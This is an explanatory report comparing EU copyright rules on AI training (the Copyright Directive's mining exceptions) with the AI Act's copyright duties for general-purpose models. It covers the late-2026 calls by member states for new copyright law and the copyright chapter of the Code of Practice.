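# The November 2026 call by fifteen EU states for new AI copyright law, compared with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

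## Which EU laws govern the training of AI on copyrighted works?

On 20 November 2026, Germany and fourteen other EU member states asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose new copyright law for artificial intelligence. The EU already has two sets of rules on the subject. Copyright law determines whether a company may copy a book, song or photograph to train an AI model. The AI Act, a 2024 law on AI products, requires companies that put large models on the EU market to adopt a policy for complying with copyright and to publish a summary of their training material. Neither entitles an author to payment for training that copyright law permits.

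### Why training needs permission or an exception

To train a model, a company first collects material, typically with a crawler, a program that moves through the web and downloads what it finds. The company stores the files, cleans them and converts them to a uniform format. It then trains the model on them, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it is good at predicting text or producing images. Most of these steps make copies. De la Vega (2026) writes in *Copyright and AI training*, a study for the European Audiovisual Observatory, that training typically involves "massive acts of reproduction" and sometimes the extraction of content from databases.

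Copyright arises automatically, without registration, and gives its holder a set of exclusive rights, as the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) recalls. One of these is the right to authorise or forbid reproduction, which is why copies matter. Since 2001, EU law has defined this right very broadly to cover direct and indirect, temporary and permanent copies, in any form, of all or part of a work. A file stored on a server for an afternoon can therefore be a copy in the legal sense, even if no one ever looks at it.

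Other rights can come into play too. De la Vega lists the separate protection of databases, the rights in computer programs, and a right of press publishers over certain online uses of their articles. On the other side, some material is free for anyone to take. Copyright does not protect mere facts or data, and it expires. An older exception also covers certain temporary copies that arise in a technical process. For whatever remains, the rule is simple: the company needs the rights holder's permission unless an exception applies. The AI Act repeats this rule in *Recital 105*, as the European Commission publishes it. (A recital is one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. It helps courts to interpret the articles but is not itself a rule.)

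The law is less clear on training itself than on the downloading and storing that come before it. A Hungarian court has asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Like Company v Google Ireland*, whether training a chatbot's language model is an act of reproduction. As of July 2026, according to de la Vega, the Court had not yet taken a position on generative AI and copyright.

### The two exceptions for text and data mining

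The two copyright exceptions that matter for AI are in *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Copyright Directive. Both concern "text and data mining", which the Directive defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. The Commission drafted the proposal in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, and the Directive does not mention AI. Whether its definition covers training models that generate new text and images is disputed. But soon after the Directive was adopted, Parliament said that lawmakers had added the broader exception partly to help develop AI.

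Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities, libraries and museums, to copy works they have lawful access to for text and data mining for scientific research. They must store the copies securely and may keep them, for instance to verify results. Rights holders cannot opt out, and contract terms that forbid such mining are unenforceable. Rights holders may only take measures that protect the security and integrity of their networks and databases.

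The Copyright Directive narrows this privilege by defining a research organisation strictly. The organisation has to work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or pursue a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results. An AI company can work with a university in a public-private partnership, but it cannot bring its own training under Article 3 by founding an institute that it controls and whose findings it gets first.

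Article 4 allows anyone, including commercial AI companies, to copy works for text and data mining for any purpose, and to keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Unlike Article 3, it also covers computer programs. The exception is subject to two conditions.

The work must be lawfully accessible. The Directive's articles do not define this, but two recitals give examples, including access through a subscription and content that is freely available online. Neither recital addresses pirated copies that anyone can download.

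The other condition is that the rights holder has not opted out, that is, "expressly reserved" the use of the work "in an appropriate manner". Under recital 18, only machine-readable means are appropriate for content on the open web, such as metadata or a website's terms and conditions. For other content, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough. Once a rights holder has opted out, Article 4 no longer covers the work, and a company needs permission to mine it.

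Suppose a photographer puts a portfolio on an open website. Under Article 3, a university team may copy the pictures for a research project even if the photographer objects or has opted out. If Article 4 does cover AI training, a company may copy them for a commercial image generator unless the site carries a valid opt-out, in which case the company needs permission.

Where Article 4 applies, it lifts the rights over copying and extraction, but not the right to control how a work reaches the public. It may allow a company to copy a work for mining, but it does not allow the company to publish that work. All the exceptions in this part of the Directive must also pass a general test in EU copyright law. They apply only in special cases, and they must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the works or unreasonably prejudice the rights holders' legitimate interests. Critics of the Article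 4 exception can invoke this test, but its wording is too general to decide much by itself.

Article 4 makes no provision for payment, although the drafters had evidently considered the possibility, since the next article, on the use of works in digital teaching, expressly lets member states provide "fair compensation" for rights holders. Under recital 17, however, member states should not provide for compensation for uses under the text and data mining "exceptions". The plural seems to include Article 4, but the recital's reasoning, that the exception is limited to scientific research and so does minimal harm, fits only Article 3. *The New Copyright Directive*, a commentary published on Wolters Kluwer's blog platform, also discusses the recital in connection with the research exception. Recital 17 therefore looks like weak support for the view that EU law forbids payment under Article 4,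 but it gives authors no claim to payment either.

Under the present rules, rights holders receive no payment unless they opt out. Opting out restores their power to refuse, so they can sell a licence to a company willing to pay for one. De la Vega makes this point in answer to the complaint that the exceptions include no remuneration.

### How the AI Act differs from copyright law

Copyright is a private right, and its owner can sue anyone who copies a work without permission. The AI Act belongs to the same family of law as the safety rules for toys and machinery. Such laws set conditions that a maker must meet to sell a product, and public authorities check compliance. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, describes the Act as a set of rules for AI systems and models on the EU's internal market. The Act mainly aims to keep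 that market working and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

The AI Act neither creates nor removes copyright, and *Recital 108* in the European Commission's edition confirms that the Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright rules. A company can therefore comply with one set of rules and breach the other. One that has licensed every work it used but publishes no summary of its training material complies with copyright law and breaches the AI Act. A company with an exemplary copyright policy and a complete summary can still lose an infringement case if it made a copy without the permission it needed.

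The relevant part of the AI Act concerns *general-purpose AI models*. Article 3 of the Act, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 3* page, defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems or applications. Large language models are the obvious example. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It also distinguishes the model from the *system* built on it. A chatbot, for example, is a system, and the language model inside it is the general-purpose model.

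The duties fall on the *provider*, the person, company or public body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. This includes providers of free models. Under *Article 2 Scope*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition, the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, whether they are based in the EU or in a third country. This is normal for a law about products, since it applies to the sale.

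Providers of these models have two duties that concern copyright, both in the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page:

- Under Article 53(1)(c), a provider must put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive.
- Under Article 53(1)(d), a provider must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content that it used to train the model, following an official template.

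Both duties have applied since 2 August 2025. They are the only specific copyright duties that the articles on general-purpose models place on providers. The content of the required policy depends on the Copyright Directive, because Article 4 of that directive creates the opt-outs that the policy must respect.

The Commission has exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88* page shows. It must entrust this work to the *AI Office*, which is part of the Commission, and the Act's references to the Office legally mean the Commission. National authorities can ask the Commission to act. Copyright disputes go instead to national courts, which may refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice.

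### Directives, regulations and who can propose them

The two laws also differ in legal form, since the AI Act is a regulation and the Copyright Directive is a directive. A regulation binds everyone directly and in the same words across the EU from the moment it enters into force, as the European Commission's *Types of EU law* page explains. A directive obliges the member states to achieve a result but lets them choose how, so each state has to write the rules into its own law, a step called transposition. French and German courts hearing cases about AI training will therefore each apply their own country's version of Article 4 of the directive.

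Member states have some freedom in how they transpose a directive into national law, but it is limited. In May 2026 the Court of Justice ruled on the press publishers' right in the Copyright Directive, in a case that involved Meta. De la Vega reports that the court held that a member state may not replace the publishers' right to forbid a use with only a right to compensation. A government that wants to change the Directive's balance therefore has good reason to seek the change at EU level.

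A new EU copyright law would need a proposal from the Commission, as EU legislative acts do except in the few cases where the treaties provide otherwise. The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes the usual process, which also produced the Copyright Directive. The Commission sends its proposal to the elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of member states' ministers. Both can amend the text, and both must agree on it before it becomes law. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which depends on both the number of states in favour and their populations.

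Ministers who want a law therefore have to ask the Commission to propose one. Under Article 241 in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), the Council may request a proposal by simple majority, for which fifteen of the twenty-seven member states would be enough. The Commission can decline, but it must give the Council its reasons. Parliament has a similar right. A joint call by a group of ministers, outside any Council vote, does not trigger even the duty to give reasons. Nor does it bind the governments that made it, which can still vote against any eventual text. Its force is political, because it shows the Commission how many votes a proposal might attract.

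A proposal would also take time to become law. Between July 2019 and December 2022, laws that Parliament and Council agreed at the first reading took 13 months on average, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024). The Copyright Directive took longer. The Commission proposed it in September 2016, and Parliament and Council approved it in March and April 2019. The states had until 7 June 2021, nearly five years after the proposal, to transpose it (European Sources Online, *Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright and related rights*). A regulation would not need to be transposed, but it would still have to be negotiated.

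On 13 May 2026, before the ministers made their call, the Commission invited evidence for a review of the Copyright Directive and for what it called a "targeted legislative initiative" on copyright.

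## What did the fifteen states ask for in November 2026?

On 20 November 2026, six months into the Commission's copyright review, the culture ministers of fifteen EU states called for the review to produce a bill soon. They made the call in Brussels, at a Council meeting of the EU's culture and media ministers. The fifteen had put copyright and generative AI on the agenda under the motto "time to act", as Schlinger (2026) reports in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*. Wolfram Weimer, Germany's minister of state for culture and media, led the initiative.

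The demands are publicly known mainly from the German government's press release and news reports, not from the ministers' joint text. Weimer's statements need to be read with some care, because he spoke sometimes for the group and sometimes for himself, and the difference is not always clear.

### The demands

In their central and best-documented request, Germany and fourteen other member states asked the Commission to present a legislative proposal "as soon as possible" to strengthen copyright in the age of AI, according to Weimer's office. *15 EU-Staaten wollen Urheberrecht an KI-Zeitalter anpassen* (2026), a news report from the same day, has almost the same wording. The ministers apparently named no date or legal form, so the Commission could amend the Copyright Directive or draft a separate regulation. The word "strengthen" shows that they were not asking for another exception that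 favours AI companies.

The ministers also want appropriate payment. Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, attributes to the participating states the view that authors and other rights holders should receive it when their content is used for AI. In the passages that Schlinger quotes, Weimer's office expresses the same hope for a future EU framework. Nobody has put a figure on "appropriate", and several larger questions are open too:

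- Which use would trigger payment? It could be the copying of works to train a model, or also a chatbot's retrieval of a news article to answer a question.
- Who would pay? The company that develops a model is often not the one that builds a product on it.
- Who would receive the money? A novelist and the novel's publisher may both have a claim, and the call does not divide the payment between them.
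- Could the rights holder refuse? Under a licensing system, a company has to ask first and negotiate a price. Under a statutory scheme, it could use the work without asking and would owe money afterwards. Both could count as appropriate payment.

Hesse attributes the demands for more transparency about training data and better means of enforcing existing copyright to Weimer, not to the group. Providers already have to publish a summary of their training content, so asking for more implies that Weimer finds the summary insufficient. A longer summary might satisfy this demand, or meeting it might require giving authors a right to find out whether a company used a particular book or song. Weimer's reported words do not make clear whether authors would enforce their rights in court or before a supervisory authority.

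The last demand, which favours AI companies, is that they should still be able to access protected content lawfully, Hesse reports. This could mean keeping the text and data mining exception or making licences easier to obtain, in which case the exception might shrink. Either way, a general ban on training with protected works would be incompatible with the demand.

The Commission had combined payment and access before the ministers did. In its own call for evidence, it said it wanted to improve the conditions for creators' remuneration while making it easier for AI providers to access protected content. The think tank Open Future, which quotes the call in *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), objects that these aims conflict, because stricter rules on opt-outs make training data harder to get and broader exceptions leave rights holders without payment. As far as the reports show, the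 fifteen states did not explain how they would resolve this conflict.

In the German press release, Weimer's office praised an initiative for a "better copyright environment" for creativity and innovation in Europe, which is nearly the title of the Commission consultation that Open Future answered. The ministers were therefore pressing the Commission to turn its own project into legislation. They added urgency and public support, but did little to narrow down what the law should contain.

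The AI Act does not appear in Hesse's account or in the passages Schlinger quotes from the press release, though the joint text may refer to it. The central request is for stronger copyright, a request the Commission could meet without changing the AI Act's two copyright duties. Hesse points out that, for now, the initiative creates no new obligations for AI companies.

### The states behind the call

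Hesse names France, Poland and Spain among the supporters, and Schlinger names Germany, Austria, France, the Netherlands and Spain. Together they name six of the fifteen states. The identity of the other nine is less clear.

The group grew from eleven countries to fifteen in the last days before the meeting. On 17 November, Euronews reported in *‘Time for action’* (2026) that Germany and ten others were urging the Commission to propose new legislation. Four more had joined by 20 November. The same motto appears in the reports from both dates, so the four probably signed the existing text rather than making a separate appeal.

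In later coverage, *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) describes Germany as part of a coalition of fourteen. The German press release, which Hesse links to, has a headline about fourteen states joining a German initiative, which makes fifteen with Germany. The most likely explanation is therefore that the article left one state out of its count.

For a Commission proposal, a qualified majority in the Council normally requires 55% of member states, which means fifteen of the twenty-seven, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The six named states alone have nearly three-fifths of the population. If all fifteen governments voted for the same text, they would meet the first condition exactly and either meet the second or come close to it. But it is far from certain that they would all support the same text, because they have so far agreed only that there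 should be a proposal, and the hard bargaining would be over its content.

### How the states came to ask for a law

In May 2025, culture ministers were still trying to protect copyright through the AI Act. Italy, Portugal and Spain used a note, *The value of the Culture and creative sectors* (Council of the EU, 2025), to ask for safeguards in the Act's draft Code of Practice.

Later that year, the Council of the EU summarised member states' views on further steps at EU level. A majority of those that replied wanted immediate further action, while a few preferred caution about extra measures on transparency and licensing. The summary also described creators as having little practical ability to detect and pursue infringements, and identified enforcement as a central challenge. The wish for better enforcement had therefore been raised well before Weimer voiced it in November.

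Parliament then went further than the governments. On 10 March 2026 it adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI with 460 votes in favour. The German member Axel Voss led the work on the underlying report. Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) covered the vote. The resolution does not bind the Commission. In it, Parliament saw evidence that providers of generative AI were widely breaking copyright rules, and accused them of collecting works from the internet without authorisation, ignoring opt-outs, using pirated sources and failing to seek licences.

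Parliament concluded that current copyright law was not enough. It called for an additional legal framework to clarify how AI companies should license works and to deal with infringements. Parliament wanted the framework to create a working licensing market and restore rights holders' bargaining power. It also considered the AI Act incomplete without robust copyright protection. These passages appear in *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (Council of the EU, 2026), a note that eight governments wrote two months later.

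The report behind the resolution contained more specific ideas. IPPT's *EU-Report and motion on copyright and generative AI* (2026), a summary from shortly before the vote, lists a General Copyright Protection Regulation, transparency obligations, fair remuneration, and machine-readable opt-outs with a register that the EU's intellectual property office would manage. Parliament can change a report before adopting it, so this list is a better guide to what the drafters wanted than to the final resolution. Transparency and fair remuneration remained central, according to Bion's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration*.

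The eight governments were Austria, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain. They submitted their note on 8 May 2026, for a Council meeting on 11 and 12 May. They quoted Parliament at length, including its call for new law, but asked only for a thorough assessment of the EU's copyright framework and an exchange of views on the proposals to take forward. Bion's headline describes the eight as favouring fair remuneration, and they may well have done so, but they did not ask for it in the note.

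The ministers discussed the subject for nearly an hour on 12 May, at Spain's request. *AI and Copyright* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that several of them called on the Commission to reopen the copyright debate thoroughly. France contributed little, and its culture minister was absent. Its support in November is therefore one of the more significant changes, since France is the EU's second most populous state. The Netherlands and Poland were not among the eight states that wrote the May note either.

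The Commission invited evidence for its review the day after that debate. The debate can hardly have been the reason, as the Commission had already told Parliament in April that a review and a public consultation were coming. But the invitation meant that the assessment the eight states had requested was under way, so repeating the request in November would have achieved little. The obvious next step was to ask for a proposal, and at least seven states that had not signed the May note joined in asking for one.

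### The reaction of authors' societies

The organisations that collect money for authors welcomed the November call. Schlinger reports that Tobias Holzmüller, chief executive of the German music licensing body GEMA, called it a significant step. He thanked Weimer for leading the effort and said Europe was finally moving forward with legislation against the "theft" of protected content by AI. GESAC, the umbrella organisation of European authors' societies, called the joint statement "a strong signal" and saw growing recognition that legislation was needed to secure creators' rights and remuneration.

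These organisations have a direct interest in the outcome, because any system of collective payment would probably run through societies like GEMA. By using the word "theft", Holzmüller also assumes that training without a licence is illegal even where the rights holder has not opted out. That is still disputed. If the text and data mining exception covers such training, the copying is lawful and the complaint is about the law itself.

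Authors' societies and governments might later disagree about authorisation. After the ministers' debate in May, GESAC (2026) criticised the training of AI models on protected works "without authorisation, transparency and remuneration". The demands reported in November cover transparency and remuneration but not authorisation, and they include continued lawful access for AI companies. A law could therefore give GESAC's members money and information without giving them the power to refuse training.

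### The appeal of 3 December

Less than two weeks after the culture ministers' meeting, Germany led another appeal to the Commission, this time by thirteen states. The states made the appeal on Thursday 3 December, according to 24 ore's *Trembëdhjetë vende të BE-së kërkojnë që kompanitë e inteligjencës artificiale të paguajnë* (2026). Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) describes the aim as revising EU copyright rules to require AI companies to pay creators. These would include artists, writers and musicians, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Treze países da UE pedem que empresas de IA remunerem criadores* (2026).

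Teraz.sk's Slovak report, *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026), is the most precise about the method. According to the report, the thirteen states asked the Commission to *consider* a statutory right to remuneration for creators whose works are used to develop AI. A remuneration right is a legal claim to be paid for a use that the rights holder cannot forbid or has not forbidden. It differs from a licence fee, which a company pays to obtain permission.

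In November the ministers asked for appropriate payment but, as far as is known, did not choose a method. In December the thirteen cautiously proposed a specific one. A remuneration right would also be one way to combine payment with lawful access, because companies could keep using works without negotiating over each one.

It is unclear in which forum the thirteen made their appeal, and whether all of them were among the fifteen. The smaller number therefore does not show that support had fallen. A government can also want a new copyright law without wanting this particular right in it. But if all thirteen came from the original group, two of its members did not join the more specific appeal. Thirteen is also one state short of the simple majority the Council needs to formally request a proposal.

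The appeal came six days after Germany sent the Commission its own payment model, and it looks like an attempt to win allies for that general approach. But the two proposals may differ. Mills describes a German scheme in which payment depends on AI output that competes with human work, while Teraz.sk describes the appeal as seeking a right that depends on the use of works in AI development. Unless one of these reports is imprecise, the thirteen did not endorse the details of the German model.

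## What must a provider's copyright policy do, and what does the Code of Practice add?

The AI Act's duty to have a copyright policy had applied for more than fifteen months when the ministers made their call. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to put in place a policy to comply with EU law on copyright and related rights, and in particular to identify and comply with opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The Act leaves the rest of the policy's content open, and the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules from July 2025, specifies it for the companies that sign.

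The 2026 amendment of the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the wording of Article 53(1)(c). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the main changes. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments in the text of the Act, shows Article 53(1)(c) with the same wording that the Code's drafters quoted a year earlier.

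### The wording of the duty

A provider must "put in place" a policy, which suggests that it has to apply the policy as well as write it. But the public has no right to see it. The same article requires providers to publish the training-data summary and to give technical documentation to the authorities on request, but it doesn't require them to publish or hand over the policy. The AI Office can presumably ask for a copy, since providers must cooperate with the Commission.

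The policy must aim to comply with EU law on "copyright and related rights". Related rights belong to performers, record producers and broadcasters, among others, so a single recording of a song can involve rights held by the composer, the singer and the record company. The Act's words "in particular" make opt-outs the most important item in the policy, but not the only one. A policy of respecting every opt-out while copying from pirate libraries would be incomplete, because the text and data mining exception also requires lawful access.

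To "identify and comply with" opt-outs, a provider must look for them itself rather than wait for authors to complain. It must then leave the opted-out works out of its mining or obtain permission.

The Act does not define "state-of-the-art technologies", the phrase that determines how thoroughly a provider must look for opt-outs. The standard presumably rises as tools improve, so a method that was good enough in 2025 may not be in 2028. The word "including" before the phrase makes technology one means among several, so an opt-out in a contract with a picture agency also counts, even if no software can read it.

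### Training outside the EU

Article 53(1)(c) does not mention where training takes place, but under the European Commission's *Recital 106*, any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the policy duty, wherever the copying for training happened. This is meant to stop providers from gaining an advantage on the EU market by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's own.

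Suppose a company copies European news sites from servers in Virginia, trains its model there and then sells the model in Germany. On a broad reading of the duty, its policy has to honour those sites' opt-outs. On a narrower reading, the policy only has to cover compliance with EU copyright law, so if that law does not govern copying in Virginia, the company has nothing to comply with there. The recital clearly supports the broad reading, since its aim of equal conditions would fail if companies could escape the standard by moving their servers.

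But under settled case law of the Court of Justice, a recital has no binding force of its own and cannot justify a departure from what the articles provide. A provider could therefore accept that it needs a policy and still argue that the recital cannot extend EU copyright law to training done outside the EU. *All AIs on the EU AI Act's Copyright Provisions*, a law journal article, discusses this extraterritorial reach as one of the Act's regulatory difficulties. The broad reading seems better, because the narrow one would leave the duty with little effect on companies that train abroad.

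### Which providers need a policy

Open-source developers must also have a copyright policy and provide a training-data summary, as Osborne Clarke's text shows. This makes sense, since giving a model away does not change how its developer obtained the training material. The Act does exempt providers of many free and open-source models from two other duties, on technical documentation and on information for companies that build products with the model. To qualify, a provider must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model and must publish its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

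Small firms get no exemption from Article 53(1)(c) either. The Code makes some allowance for their size, but only in one of its commitments.

Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 use computing power as a rough test of whether a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. It normally does if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Its copyright policy then has to cover only the data it used for the modification. A firm that adapts an open model to its own customer letters will usually stay far below this threshold.

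Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, according to Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published*. In November 2026, therefore, the duty did not yet apply to some of the models whose training had caused the dispute.

### What the Code is

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states, have since confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

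The Code's copyright chapter, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, expands only on the duty to have a copyright policy. According to its recitals, following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law. Signatories are responsible for checking that their measures satisfy a member state's version of the copyright rules before they copy anything there, and they bear the risk that a court will require more than the Code does.

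Signatories accept the five measures for every general-purpose model they place on the EU market. The measures on crawling don't distinguish between servers inside and outside the EU. The argument about recital 106 therefore has little bearing on what signatories have promised the AI Office.

### A written policy

Under Measure 1.1, signatories commit to draw up a copyright policy, keep it up to date and implement it. They also commit to describe it in a single document that incorporates the Code's other measures, and to assign responsibility for it within the company. The measure does not qualify these commitments with "reasonable" or "proportionate".

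The Code encourages signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy but does not commit them to doing so. Authors who want to know how a company decides what to copy therefore depend largely on what it chooses to reveal. Even a published summary could leave out the most important internal instructions, such as what engineers should do when an opt-out is ambiguous.

### Lawful access and piracy sites

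Under Measure 1.2, which covers crawling, signatories commit not to circumvent effective technical protection, and in particular to respect paywalls and subscription barriers. They also commit to keep their crawlers away from websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the wider European Economic Area recognise as "persistently and repeatedly" infringing copyright on a commercial scale. An EU website is to link to the official lists of these sites (Clifford Chance, *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers*, 2025).

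Both commitments are firm, so a signatory that crawls a listed site breaches the Code even if it tried to avoid doing so. But the commitment on listed sites covers only websites that an authority has recognised as infringing by the time of crawling. Crawling a website full of stolen novels before that recognition does not breach this commitment, even if an authority later recognises the site as infringing.

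Measure 1.2 also covers only data that companies collect with web crawlers, whether they run the crawlers themselves or have others run them on their behalf. A company that obtained a pirated library through file-sharing software could argue that it had not breached the measure. It would still have trouble relying on the text and data mining exception, which requires lawful access however the company obtains its files.

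### Opt-outs

Measure 1.3 contains the most detailed commitments. Signatories must use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a website's owner wants crawlers to avoid. This commitment is unqualified for the current version of the robots.txt protocol, but it covers a new version only if the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the protocol, shows that AI companies and publishers can implement it.

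Signatories also commit to respect "other appropriate machine-readable protocols", such as metadata, which is information attached to an individual photograph or to its location on the web. Metadata in the picture file could help photographers whose work appears on many other people's websites, because they control the file but not those sites' robots.txt. Clifford Chance also mentions llms.txt, a proposed file for communicating with language models, though the Code does not name it.

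The Code obliges AI providers to obey an "appropriate" opt-out protocol if an international or European standards organisation has adopted it. Otherwise, the protocol must be state-of-the-art, technically implementable, widely adopted by rights holders and generally agreed through an inclusive process at EU level. AI providers take part in that process, so they have some say over whether the Code obliges them to obey such a protocol.

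The Code may therefore require less than copyright law does. Suppose a newspaper forbids text and data mining in its website's terms and conditions but sets no restriction in robots.txt. The Copyright Directive's recitals mention terms and conditions as a possible form of opt-out, and courts must decide whether a particular clause is sufficiently machine-readable. The Code preserves the newspaper's right to opt out in this way but does not specifically commit signatories to look for such a clause, so a signatory can comply fully with Measure 1.3 and still infringe copyright.

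Under the measure, signatories commit to publish information for rights holders about their crawlers, how those crawlers treat robots.txt, and any other steps they take to respect opt-outs. They must also offer automatic notification of changes, for example through a web feed. A publisher can use this information to block the right crawler by name, but it does not include what that crawler has already collected.

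When an AI company also runs a search engine, publishers may hesitate to refuse AI training if this could make their pages harder to find. The Code encourages but does not require these companies to ensure that an opt-out does not "directly" harm a page's place in the search index. The word "directly" also leaves room for effects that a company can describe as incidental.

### Infringing outputs

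A model can reproduce parts of its training material, such as song lyrics. Under Measure 1.4, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent infringing reproduction. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms. Developers of open-source models may instead warn users in the documentation, which avoids adding a restriction to an open licence.

Measure 1.4 calls for proportionate safeguards against infringing outputs, but the Code does not set an acceptable failure rate, name a technique or require a test. According to the Code's recitals, commitments that call for proportionate measures should take account of a provider's size. A filter that catches long quotations but misses short ones could therefore be proportionate for a company with twenty employees and inadequate for Google. Measure 1.4 is the only one of the five measures that uses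 the term "proportionate", so this allowance for small firms does not apply to the measures on robots.txt or piracy sites.

Measure 1.4 applies whether the provider builds its own chatbot or supplies the model to another company. But it covers only outputs that reproduce protected training content, so it does not apply to a new song that competes with songs in the training data without copying them. Such competition is a large part of what musicians and illustrators complain about.

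### Complaints

Measure 1.5 obliges signatories to name an electronic point of contact and to accept complaints from rights holders and their representatives, including collecting societies such as GEMA. Complaints must be sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated. Signatories must act on them diligently, without arbitrariness and "within a reasonable time". They may disregard a complaint that is manifestly unfounded or identical to one they have already answered for the same rights holder.

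The Code sets no deadline, so a "reasonable time" could mean two weeks or several months. The requirement that complaints be precise may cause more difficulty. Complaints under the measure concern breaches of the Code, and the company holds most of the evidence for a breach, such as crawler logs and data filters. A newspaper can check its own server records for a crawler that ignored robots.txt, but a novelist whose book came from a pirate site has no comparable records.

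The company itself decides the complaint, and the Code does not entitle a successful complainant to any remedy, such as money or the removal of a work from the training data. But rights holders keep all their legal remedies, so they can complain and sue at the same time.

### What signing gives a company, and who has signed

Signing the Code makes it easier for a provider to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways. Signatories also belong to a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. Culture Action Europe reported that, during the first year, the AI Office planned not to penalise signatories that had not fully implemented the Code, as long as they acted in good faith and cooperated. That period ended in August 2026.

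A company that does not sign the Code still needs a copyright policy. Article 53(4) lets it use other methods, but it must demonstrate that they are "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Signatories can still be found in breach, because only a harmonised technical standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. Until the EU publishes one, the same paragraph allows providers to rely on a code to show that they comply.

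Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the code's first signatories. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026 and 21 in September. Eight companies had been removed and one, AI Studio Delta, had been added. The Commission gave no reason on the page. The missing companies are little known, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, so the change is weak evidence about support among the leading developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were still on the September list.

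Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Euronews reported. The copyright chapter alone cannot explain the refusal, because the Commission had already made clear that companies could leave out individual chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). In 2026 the Commission named Meta among the companies that had committed to a separate code on marking AI-generated content, so Meta's objection was not to codes in general.

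The AI developer xAI signed only one of the Code's three chapters, the one on safety and security. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI described the Code's copyright provisions as "clearly over-reach". Google signed the Code but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences.

TechInformed reported that no Chinese companies were among the early signatories, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba appears on the September 2026 list. The Code covers most of the big American developers and several European ones, but not some important producers of openly available models. Unless those producers publish their own policies, an author has only the general wording of Article 53(1)(c) as a guide.

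### How the chapter changed during drafting

The chapter was finalised after a dispute over the third draft, which appeared in March 2025. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, presented it as simpler and clearer than the earlier texts. As chair and vice-chair of the copyright section, they had condensed the second draft's eleven measures into six. They had also removed the separate performance indicators but worked some of them into the measures.

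The cultural sector remained dissatisfied with the simplified draft. Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations, objected that creators would have to use robots.txt to opt out. This was slightly overstated, since the draft also included a commitment to make "best efforts" to respect other protocols. But the underlying concern was justified, because only the robots.txt commitment was unconditional. Agence Europe's *Rights holders and authors’ collectives concerned about direction* reports wider criticism of the draft, including of its rules on copyright and complaints.

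The final text differs from the third draft in several places:

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Piracy sites | "Reasonable efforts" to exclude them from crawling | Commitment to exclude them |
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | "Best efforts" to identify and respect them | Commitment to do so, if the protocol meets the conditions |
| Data that others have crawled | "Reasonable efforts" to find out whether the crawlers followed robots.txt | No commitment |
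| Infringing outputs | "Reasonable efforts" against memorisation that leads to repeated infringement | "Appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against infringing reproduction |
| Complaints | Companies must accept them, but no express commitment to act | Companies must act within a reasonable time, with two exceptions |
| Allowance for small firms | Applies to all commitments | Applies to commitments that require proportionate measures |

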